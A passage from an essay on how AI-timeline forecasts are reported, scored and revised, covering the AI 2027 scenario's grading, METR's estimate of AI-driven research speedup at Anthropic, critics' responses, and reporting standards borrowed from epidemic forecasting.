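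Lifland had considered adding a disclaimer in June 2025 but hesitated because he feared that people outside the rationalist community, the online circle where much of this debate takes place, would conclude that the forecast was useless. He thought it was quite informative. He added that this might be motivated reasoning, and that he had been frustrated when earlier forecasts left out the same warning. The critic he was answering thought leaving it out was the bigger risk, since a well-publicised takedown would damage trust in the forecast more than a plain statement at the start.

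Neither of them offered evidence about how readers react. Lifland's worry is reasonable, though, because readers who see "high uncertainty" know to trust a forecast less but not how much less. Some will ignore the warning and others will dismiss the whole forecast. A disclaimer with numbers would serve both better. The team could have written that it saw a 45% chance that each doubling would take less time than the last, and that its central date was January 2027 if that happened and September 2028 if it didn't. A reader who doubts the assumption could then add about 20 months without discarding the rest.

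Lifland thought the page already did something like this by showing three forecasts side by side at the top, including one with a median of 2032. Attentive readers of the supplement probably understood this, but most visitors never reached it.

### Giving a range instead

Toby Ord's advice in his essay on broad timelines is to stop summarising a forecast as one year. If a forecaster says "four years", Ord argues, nearly everyone hears "between three and five". Most people also treat a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He split Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top experts by American presidential terms instead:

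| When it arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Policymakers can easily see from these periods that a plan for only one of them would probably fail. They couldn't see this from Kokotajlo's median of 2030 alone.

One of Ord's readers tried giving friends a range, saying that it could well be between 2030 and 2040, but they found this uselessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out that it will happen before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Someone else proposed giving the median and the two quartiles, as American universities do for admitted students' test scores, but the first reader expected three numbers to confuse people even more.

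Ord also fears that officials who hear a wide range will pick whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't, because the experts consider that outcome credible too.

If an audience will remember only one number, a probability for a fixed deadline is a better choice than a date. "A 28% chance by January 2029" can't be confused with a mode or a median, and readers can compare it directly with later revisions. In the invented forecast above, for example, the chance by the end of 2027 falls from 30% to 10%. The deadline also prevents officials from choosing their own date, though some will still take 28% to mean "no", and headline writers can still drop the probability and keep the year.

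### Forecasts that come with a demand

Forecasters sometimes oversimplify their own results. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, with the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the post, they wrote that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The subtitle leaves out that condition, and "after all" suggests that the 2025 scenario had been a firm prediction, a misreading the team had spent January correcting.

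The post then argues that if such an AI is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause frontier development or at least slow it substantially, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

*AI 2027* had denied in a footnote, quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, that it mixed prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The November post is consistent with that denial, because its authors want the prediction to fail. But it does present a prediction and a recommendation together, and readers have to decide whether that makes the forecast less trustworthy.

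The best argument for presenting the forecast and the recommendation together is that the date holds only if nobody deliberately slows down, and the recommendation is that somebody should. A reader who sees the date alone may think it is inevitable. A forecaster who expects the event within 14 months also can't easily spend several of them on a separate policy paper.

Honesty was also a reason to include the group's policy view in the November post. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the same group had proposed in July that the world delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies and spreading power among more companies and countries. Leaving that view out would have made their position harder to see without making them neutral.

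Publishing the forecast separately from the call for a pause also has advantages. The call for a pause depends on claims that no timelines model contains. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align such an AI with human intentions, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it. A reader could accept the forecast and dispute both claims. When the forecast and the call for a pause appear in one post, opponents of a pause have a motive to reject the date and supporters have a motive not to check it.

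The forecasters have a similar motive. They wanted a slowdown before they made the November forecast, and an early date helps their case, so outsiders have reason to check the work closely. But during 2025 the forecasters moved their dates later, which made a pause look less urgent and is some evidence against bias.

Haste is a more serious concern. The post opens with a warning that the team wanted to publish quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Lifland had been similarly confident in June 2025, when he first wrote that titotal's criticisms would not move the team's median significantly. An error that would only embarrass the team if nobody acted on the forecast could do far more harm if the forecast persuaded governments to stop an industry. Waiting for a perfect model could also do far more harm if the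 forecast is right.

Forecasters who make a demand can reduce this problem by stating how low the probability would have to fall before they withdrew the demand. Suppose they believe that a pause would do a twentieth as much harm as it would prevent if the AI arrived on schedule. A pause is then worthwhile at any probability above 5%. If correcting an error lowers the forecast from 60% to 40%, the pause is still worthwhile, and readers can debate it without trusting the details of the model. If the forecasters' threshold is 50%, the same correction reverses the recommendation, so they should have the model checked before they make the demand.

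## Updating the forecast, scoring it and recording errors

Nobody can fully grade the November 2026 forecast until 2027 is over, and some timelines forecasts will take decades to resolve. Before then, forecasters can learn a little about their accuracy from the fact that the main event hasn't happened yet, and much more from checking their predictions about the years before it.

### Two scoring rules

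A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a grade. The Brier score is the square of the error:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score uses only $q$, the probability the forecaster gave to whatever did happen:

$$L = -\ln q$$

Lower Brier and logarithmic scores are better. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd recalls giving a 7% chance that AI would solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If the solution holds, Todd's Brier score is (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86, and his logarithmic score is −ln 0.07, or 2.66.

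| Probability given to an event that then happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 7% | 0.86 | 2.66 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

When an event happens, the Brier score penalizes a forecast of 0% only slightly more than a forecast of 1%, but the logarithmic score makes the penalty for 0% infinite. The logarithmic score is therefore better when the main worry is overconfidence, though a single careless 0% can ruin a forecaster's average score over a long record.

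Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 from saying 30% and a worse 0.25 from saying 10%.

The rules also show why forecasters learn little by waiting for the main event. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by January 2027. If it doesn't, he will have given 90% to the actual outcome, for a logarithmic score of 0.11. Someone who gave it only a 1% chance will score 0.01. Both scores are good, and the difference is too small to show who has the better view.

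### Grading *AI 2027* by its pace

Neither rule works on the *AI 2027* scenario, which mostly gives one value for each date and no probabilities. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, asked instead how fast the world was moving compared with the story. Their "pace of progress" multiplier is 1 if progress matches the scenario and 0.5 if it is half as fast. In its simplest form, it is

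$$m = \frac{\text{time the scenario takes to reach a level}}{\text{time the world takes to reach it}}$$

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI's valuation was $500 billion in October, after six months, so the multiplier (predicted time divided by actual time) is 2/6, or about 0.33. Over such short periods the multiplier is sensitive to timing, since a deal two months earlier would have given 0.5.

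The multiplier also turns a grade into a new forecast. In the scenario, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence lasts through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would last from 32 to 51 months after publication, or December 2027 to July 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they adjusted the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

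The 65% was their overall estimate in February 2026. Individual measures varied a great deal:

- **Coding benchmark.** The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes, by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, barely above the starting point of 72%.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- **AI's help with research.** This was behind, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of the year was about what they had originally assumed for the start.
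- **Computing power.** Growth was mostly on pace, but the authors doubted that any company had completed a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged that most of the story's qualitative predictions were on pace. For example, companies advertised agents as personal assistants, but few people used them.

In a note dated July 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the 65% grade to about 75%. In August they gave a range of 70–90%, but this grade covered fewer predictions. They had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which were among the worst misses, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Retiring old predictions can be reasonable, since a multiplier based on the first four months is weak evidence of the current pace. But some of the improvement may come from the shorter list, and readers need a grade for the original list to find out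 how much.

### The trouble with grading oneself

Authors who grade their own forecast make many small choices, and several affected the result. Averaging by category gave 58–66% in February, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors thought averaging over individual predictions was a worse indicator and used the lower figures, so this choice, at least, didn't make their forecast look better.

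The grade for time horizons depends heavily on which forecast curve is used for comparison. METR's measurements of 80% horizons were a success when compared with a central run of the April 2025 model, adjusted to the scenario's speed, because they were moving at 1.04 times its pace. They were moving at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the widely shared graph, which contained the coding error, and that is a clear miss. Most readers had seen only the graph, so a fair grade has to include both comparisons, as this one did.

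Qualitative predictions are easier to grade generously. The scenario predicted that coding agents would take instructions through the chat programs Slack and Teams. The authors found little sign of heavy use there but judged the prediction correct in spirit, because agents were working more independently. That judgment is probably right, but a hostile grader could have marked the prediction wrong.

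In August, the team's largest error was about public awareness of AI. The survey the team had chosen showed no increase, but the team thought people were paying much more attention and wondered whether it had picked the wrong measure. A commenter trusted the survey more than the team's impressions, on the grounds that the team mostly meets people who already care about AI. A team member agreed that readers who knew nothing else should trust the survey.

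The team publishes a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and how it resolved, so outsiders can redo the grading. It is even better to name an outside judge and fix the list of predictions and the averaging method before anyone knows the outcomes.

Other people's forecasts on the same questions also help, because they show how hard the questions were. In an AI Digest survey, participants predicted a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%, so *AI 2027* was not alone in overestimating it. Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, so this comparison was not fully independent.

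### Whose forecasts have done best

In October 2026, Todd compared how a wider range of forecasters had done over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. Anyone who expected the leaders' predictions for the next six months to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

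Some of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
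| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median predicted date for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054.

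Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. On a steady trend, going from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as from 10% to 20%, so a test on which AI scores almost nothing may be much closer to being solved than it looks.

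The first reason limits what the ranking can show. Most of the questions depended on whether the faster trend would continue. It did, so everyone who expected that looks good on all of them. If progress had slowed, the same forecasters would all have been wrong, and the superforecasters might have scored better. Forecasters who expected little effect on GDP or employment by now have also been right so far.

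Todd also grades his own forecasts, though he reports his failures in detail. He compares central estimates with outcomes and doesn't calculate scores, so a wrong estimate looks the same whether the forecaster was certain or very unsure. He counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, partly because of the 70–90% figure, which its own authors calculated.

### Five revisions and their causes

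Forecasters can score a forecast to measure how wrong it was and record the revisions they made in response. The AI Futures Project has made five large changes since April 2025.

| Revision | What moved | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Median of the time-horizon method, 18 months later | Changed model |
| December 2025 | Model's date for full coding automation, three to five years later | Changed model |
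| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's, from early 2032 to mid-2030 | New evidence |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's median to November 2027. Lifland's to January 2030 | New methods and new evidence |
| November 2026 | All the authors now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027 | New evidence that the model had almost ruled out |

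The AI Futures Project attributed much of its December 2025 revision to assuming less help from AI before coding is fully automated, although the revision could easily be mistaken for a response to slow progress. The team had good reason to make this change, but eleven months later METR estimated that AI was helping far more than the corrected model allowed. Fixing a model's known faults makes it better reasoned but doesn't guarantee that its next prediction will be more accurate.

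Most of the change in the AI Futures Project's forecasts in April 2026 came from evidence. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the causes. The team switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks and added three new AI models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

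The update doesn't give the effect of each change separately, but we can estimate them roughly by assuming that horizons grow steadily. Late 2029 was about 46 months away in December, or 8.4 doublings of 5.5 months. At four months each, those doublings take 33 months, which brings the date forward by about a year. Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, which brings it forward another six months. The total of about a year and a half matches the shift Kokotajlo reported. So about two thirds of the shift came from a faster measured trend and a third from his judgement of one impressive model.

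The August revision was smaller, and the team said its forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. The revision also based all the dates on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some of the authors had been assuming there would be none. Where an author had previously allowed for slowdowns, part of any shift to an earlier date comes from the change in assumption.

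### What a change log should hold

The team didn't announce the May 2025 revision, so readers had no easy way to learn that the forecast had moved by a year and a half.

A change log would have prevented this. Each entry should give the date, the old and new values of the same statistic for the same event, links to both versions, and the name of whoever prompted the change. It should also state whether the cause was new data, corrected data, a changed judgement, a changed model, a fixed error or a changed definition. When an update has several causes, forecasters should run the model with each change alone, as Lifland did for Johnson's suggestions.

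Small changes need explaining too. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked Kokotajlo why, when impressive new models were coming out, his most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028 and his probability of an AI better than top experts by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. These changes could both be routine. The most likely year can move by a whole year when two years are almost equally likely, and the probability of an event by a fixed deadline falls as months pass without it. With a one-sentence explanation in a log, the reader would have known whether these were the only reasons.

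### What METR found at Anthropic

The November revision followed METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment and had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October, where they interviewed about 15 employees.

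The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI growth, central estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across different ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
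| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

The 1.4 is the most awkward result. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the acceleration didn't happen. METR based its overall judgement partly on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public report.

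*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

Lifland and colleagues combined these two judgements into one figure, a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. There is more than one way to get there. Taking 80% of the benchmark's extra 0.9 gives 1.72. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives

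$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

Applying the same formula to METR's plausible range gives values from 1.2 to 2.4, and applying it to the figure for all developers gives 1.3. The value of 1.7 is therefore much less certain than it looks when given as a single number.

### The forecast that followed

Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Model had given a probability below 4% to a speedup of 1.7 or more in November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive on the team. If the speedup was real, the forecast's logarithmic score is at least 3.2, worse than Todd's score for mathematics. Lifland and colleagues put the figure in their summary and said that the estimate was surprising given their model.

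A 1.7-fold speedup is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in February AI's help with research was one of the measures furthest behind it.

The team kept the model's equations and parameter ranges, ran the simulation, and discarded every run that didn't match the speedup derived from METR's report. Among the remaining runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone was February 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

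The team also tried several simple extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extra research speedup gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
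| A toy model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the matching runs | February 2027 |

The authors, who had previously disagreed by years, now all thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo had earlier given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors' individual probabilities that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. In 13 months, readers can calculate a Brier score for each author's probability, but not for the range.

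The agreement between methods is weaker support than it looks because most of the methods extrapolate from recent Anthropic data. If those data exaggerate the speedup, most of the dates are too early.

But discarding runs leaves an unusual sample. Fewer than 4% of the runs with Kokotajlo's parameters had a speedup that large, and those runs had it because several of their inputs happened to be extreme. The team found that speedups in the remaining runs typically grew very fast. When the team also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

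The filter also treats the 1.7 as known, although METR's estimate could be wrong. Suppose a forecaster trusted the August model completely and gave a 4% probability to a speedup this large. If METR's findings were ten times as likely with such a speedup as without it, Bayes' rule would raise that probability to 29%, so a smaller speedup would still be more likely. To accept 1.7 as the most likely figure, the forecaster has to believe that the model was probably wrong. That belief is reasonable given the model's history, but the runs that pass the filter come from the same model, which the forecaster no longer trusts.

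Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and called their analysis highly preliminary. They reached no strong conclusion.

### How much faster researchers would have to be

One way to test the 1.7 figure is to work out what it implies about the people doing the research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) does this for a full doubling. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the study.

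Effective compute is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add. If computing power grows at rate $g_C$ as before and software alone has to double the total, software must grow faster by a factor of

$$\frac{2(g_C+g_S)-g_C}{g_S} = 2 + \frac{g_C}{g_S}$$

where $g_S$ is the old growth rate of software. The factor is 3 if the two used to grow equally fast and 2.5 if software grew twice as fast as computing power. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.

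Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers must be between 4 and 9 times as fast. Cotra estimates about 10 times, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported a speedup of about 12.

A speedup of 10 means that researchers do everything in a tenth of the time, not that each has a team of ten. The same method gives a factor of nearly 6 for the 1.7-fold speedup, before allowing for harder ideas.

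Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such numbers unbelievable. Tadepalli had first written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, using a speedup factor of 7. Tadepalli later worked out that this factor implied Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up frontier AI. The 98% figure assumes that making everyone $s$ times as fast is worth as much as having $s^2$ times as many people. With $s = 7$, losing the speedup is equivalent to keeping 1/49 of the researchers, or about 2%.

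OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount or computing power they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of computing power. If a team would accept 60% of its staff in exchange for the better AI, the AI is equivalent to multiplying headcount by 1.67, and the square root of that is a speedup of about 1.3. Tadepalli calculates that this speedup makes overall progress only 10% to 12% faster. Tadepalli suspects that the wording of the polls inflated the answers, since people who claim to be 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive.

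This is the strongest of Tadepalli's objections, but the survey probably sets the figure too low for Anthropic. It covers a different company and leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. In July, Kwa (2026) offered evidence for a higher figure, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code was as good as before, standard economic assumptions imply that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa presented this as a personal view that others at METR disputed. Even a factor of 2 would give an overall speedup of only about 1.2 on Cotra's simplest assumptions, so something else would have to explain the rest of the acceleration.

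### Other explanations and what they would mean

Tadepalli suggests that extra computing power for experiments could explain part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. If computing power for experiments were twice its trend, a model by Ryan Greenblatt predicts 1.24 times the usual progress with no extra help from AI. It would also make sense for Anthropic to run more experiments when AI makes researchers more productive. Tadepalli expects experiments to explain about as much of the 1.9-fold acceleration as AI's help does, so each would account for a factor of about 1.4. AI would still have prompted the extra experiments, but a company can't indefinitely increase the share of its computing power that it uses for experiments.

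Tadepalli's other evidence is that Google DeepMind's latest Gemini models caught up on public benchmarks, although the company's research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic's. If AI's help with research already decided who was ahead, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind may still trail in unreleased models.

The remaining objection would apply even if METR's measurements of progress towards automating AI research were exactly right. The forecast also predicts AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, and getting there from automated AI research could be slow if AI needs data from fields where good data are hard to collect. People with long timelines have usually doubted this step, and METR's report contains no evidence against their view.

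Davidson, whose toy model was one of the team's methods, accepted more of the evidence. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he updated strongly towards AI research being automated soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that automation. Many readers had merged these two conclusions.

An intelligence explosion needs a feedback loop that stays strong without more computing power. First, better AI has to supply much more research labour, and Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did before. Second, the extra labour has to produce more research even when computing power for experiments is scarce. He changed his view on this only slightly, because a doubling of the pace is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps, but not against a limit at several times today's pace. Third, the research has to yield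 better AI, and he became a little more optimistic that it would.

Davidson adds that if progress really did double, an explosion is more likely even if AI didn't supply the labour, because each unit of research effort must then have produced more than expected. He allows one exception, that hiring or computing power for experiments may also have grown faster. That is Tadepalli's explanation, so data on Anthropic's experiments would do more to settle the argument than another benchmark.

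Davidson was less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will keep accelerating. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, but also thought that many were correcting an earlier failure to update. He pointed out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. A forecaster who had updated then would have needed a smaller revision in November.

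### Whether five days was long enough

METR published on 5 November and the AI Futures Project on 10 November, with a request for readers to correct any mistakes. Publishing quickly was valuable if the forecast was right, because the event might be only months away. Davidson and Mowshowitz responded within eight days and Tadepalli within twelve, whereas titotal's critique came two months after *AI 2027* was released. But speed also carries a risk, because Tadepalli endorsed the report at first and had doubts only after time to reflect.

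The team was right to publish quickly, but it asked for help with the smaller problem. It invited corrections to its modelling, while critics mostly disputed the speedup of 1.7 it used as an input and what would follow from research automation. Even with the modelling corrected, the forecast would remain doubtful as long as that input was in doubt. In the same five days, the team could have run its filter for speedups of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.4 and published all three dates, so that readers who agree with Tadepalli could find the forecast that matches their view.

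It could also have labelled the post provisional and named a date for a full version, because the authors did not yet know why, in August, their model had assigned such a low probability to such a large speedup.

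## Reporting standards the field could adopt

Epidemiologists also have to publish forecasts quickly and from incomplete data, often while governments are waiting for them. Since 2019 they have agreed on some rules for this, several of which would suit AI forecasts.

### A checklist for epidemic forecasts

During the Zika epidemic, researchers published many forecasts that others found hard to check or use. *A systematic review and evaluation of Zika virus forecasting and prediction research* found that only 43% of the studies fully reported how uncertain their estimates were. At the time, epidemic forecasts had no reporting checklist like the one for clinical trials.

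*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) presents a reporting standard called EPIFORGE 2020. A committee of six drafted 20 items. A panel of 46 modellers and users of models then scored each item from 1 to 10 in three rounds by email, and suggested other items. Items that averaged 8 or more were kept, and those below 5 were dropped. The panel decided on the rest at a meeting in January 2020, and the final list has 19 items.

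| Subject | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| Aim | That the study is a forecast, its purpose, and exactly what it predicts |
| Data | Where the data came from, how the authors processed them, and the data themselves or a reason for withholding them |
| Model | The full method, the assumptions, whether the forecast came before the outcome, and the code or a reason for withholding it |
| Evaluation | How the authors tested the model, how they measured accuracy, how it compares with a simpler model, how far ahead it looks, and how uncertain it is |
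| Use | A plain summary, a dated version number, the weaknesses, what the result means for public health, and whether it applies elsewhere |

Most of this applies to AI forecasts with little change. The comparison with a simpler model would be especially useful. A forecaster could print the date from a plain extension of METR's trend beside the date from the full model, so that readers could see how much the extra assumptions change the forecast. Allowing forecasters to withhold data if they give a reason also suits AI, because companies hold much of the best evidence.

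Pollett and colleagues also distinguish forecasts of what will happen from projections of what would happen under certain conditions. By that definition, the AI Futures Project's current dates are projections, because they assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

There is little evidence on whether EPIFORGE has improved reporting. Its main recorded use is for scoring studies. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates*, for example, turned it into an 18-point score for studies that map the risk of mosquito-borne disease. Reporting was poor before EPIFORGE came out. *A meta-epidemiological assessment of transparency indicators of infectious disease models* covered 1,338 papers and found that only 14% shared both code and data, with no major change between 2019 and 2021.

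TRIPOD, an older medical checklist published in 2015 for models that predict patients' health, gives a better idea of what to expect. According to *The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor*, obstetric prediction studies reported a median of 43.9% of the required items in 2011–2015 and 46.7% in 2016–2020. So a checklist may change very little if nobody enforces it. Pollett and colleagues point out that reporting improved in other areas of medicine where journals made checklists compulsory.

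### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In spring 2020, dozens of teams began forecasting the pandemic in the United States, each in its own way. In April, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the Forecast Hub to collect these forecasts. Teams submitted predictions every week for the same quantities, one to four weeks ahead. *Chimeric forecasting* explains that a forecast of deaths consisted of 23 quantiles. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated probability of falling below, so 23 of them describe a whole distribution.

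The Hub standardised only the output, and teams could use any information and code they liked (*The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*). By May 2022 it had collected forecasts from 110 models. Each week its staff also published a combined forecast, which for much of the pandemic was the median of all the models' values at each quantile.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models over 79 weeks. Their measure penalises forecasts for giving a wide range and for missing the outcome. They compared every model with a baseline that predicted the latest week's number of deaths would repeat.

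| Forecast | Error relative to the baseline | Outcomes inside its 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 0.61 | 90% |
| Best single model | 0.63 | 93% |
| Baseline | 1 | 88% |
| Most overconfident model | 1.37 | 31% |
| Model with the largest error | 3.17 | 87% |

Nine of the 26 individual models did no better than the baseline. The combined forecast barely beat the best individual model, but nobody could have known in advance which model that would be, and the rankings changed from one phase of the pandemic to the next. Only the combined forecast beat the baseline in all 55 places. It was rarely the most accurate forecast for a given week and place, but it ranked in the top half more than three quarters of the time.

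This is the best evidence in any of these fields that common rules are useful. Without a common format, nobody could have shown that a third of the individual models were no better than repeating last week's number. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control copied the idea and set up its own hub, and American modellers started another for longer-term projections under stated scenarios.

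An AI hub would be harder to score. The Hub's staff could check a four-week forecast of deaths about a month later, whereas Lifland's date for a 90% chance of an Automated Coder is in 2070. A hub could ask for forecasts of benchmark scores and company revenues six months ahead. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that people who do well on short-term, definite questions may still do badly on AGI.

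The pandemic models were also least accurate when trends changed. They tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. AI timelines depend on whether a trend will change years from now, so even a well-run forecasting hub might mostly show how uncertain everyone should be.

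Combining forecasts also helps less when there are only a few. Applying the Hub's rule to the August 2026 dates for an Automated Coder from Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland would give a median of January 2029 and a 90% date of January 2050. Both are Halstead's dates, because they fall between the other two forecasters' dates.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* is a small AI version of the Hub, in which anyone can answer the same set of questions about the coming year. The combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public interest in AI. Unlike the Hub, the survey collects predictions only once a year, so it can't show how people respond to new evidence.

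### Rules about honesty and confidence

A team can fill in every line of a checklist and still oversell its model. Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020), in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, were worried about this during the pandemic, when politicians presented their policies as dictated by science. They proposed five principles for modellers:

- **Assumptions:** vary everything uncertain at the same time, including the equations.
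- **Hubris:** don't add detail that makes the predictions worse.
- **Framing:** match the model to its purpose, and admit the values behind it.
- **Consequences:** don't give numbers more precision than the evidence supports.
- **Unknowns:** say which questions the model can't answer.

Their example of hubris was a model of the risk from storing nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, but one crucial number, the time water takes to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand. The *AI 2027* timelines forecast had a similar problem. Lifland's 80% interval for the time horizon a superhuman coder would need ran from one month to 1,200 years, a factor of 14,400. That is almost 14 doublings, which would take more than five years at the forecast's central pace if growth were steady. Adding detail elsewhere in the model could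 do little to narrow that interval.

The manifesto's popularity is weak evidence that it worked. UOC (2020), the Open University of Catalonia's news service, reported about 1,000 supportive tweets and less criticism than Saltelli had expected. Saltelli and colleagues themselves wrote that earlier guidelines for disease modelling had not caught on.

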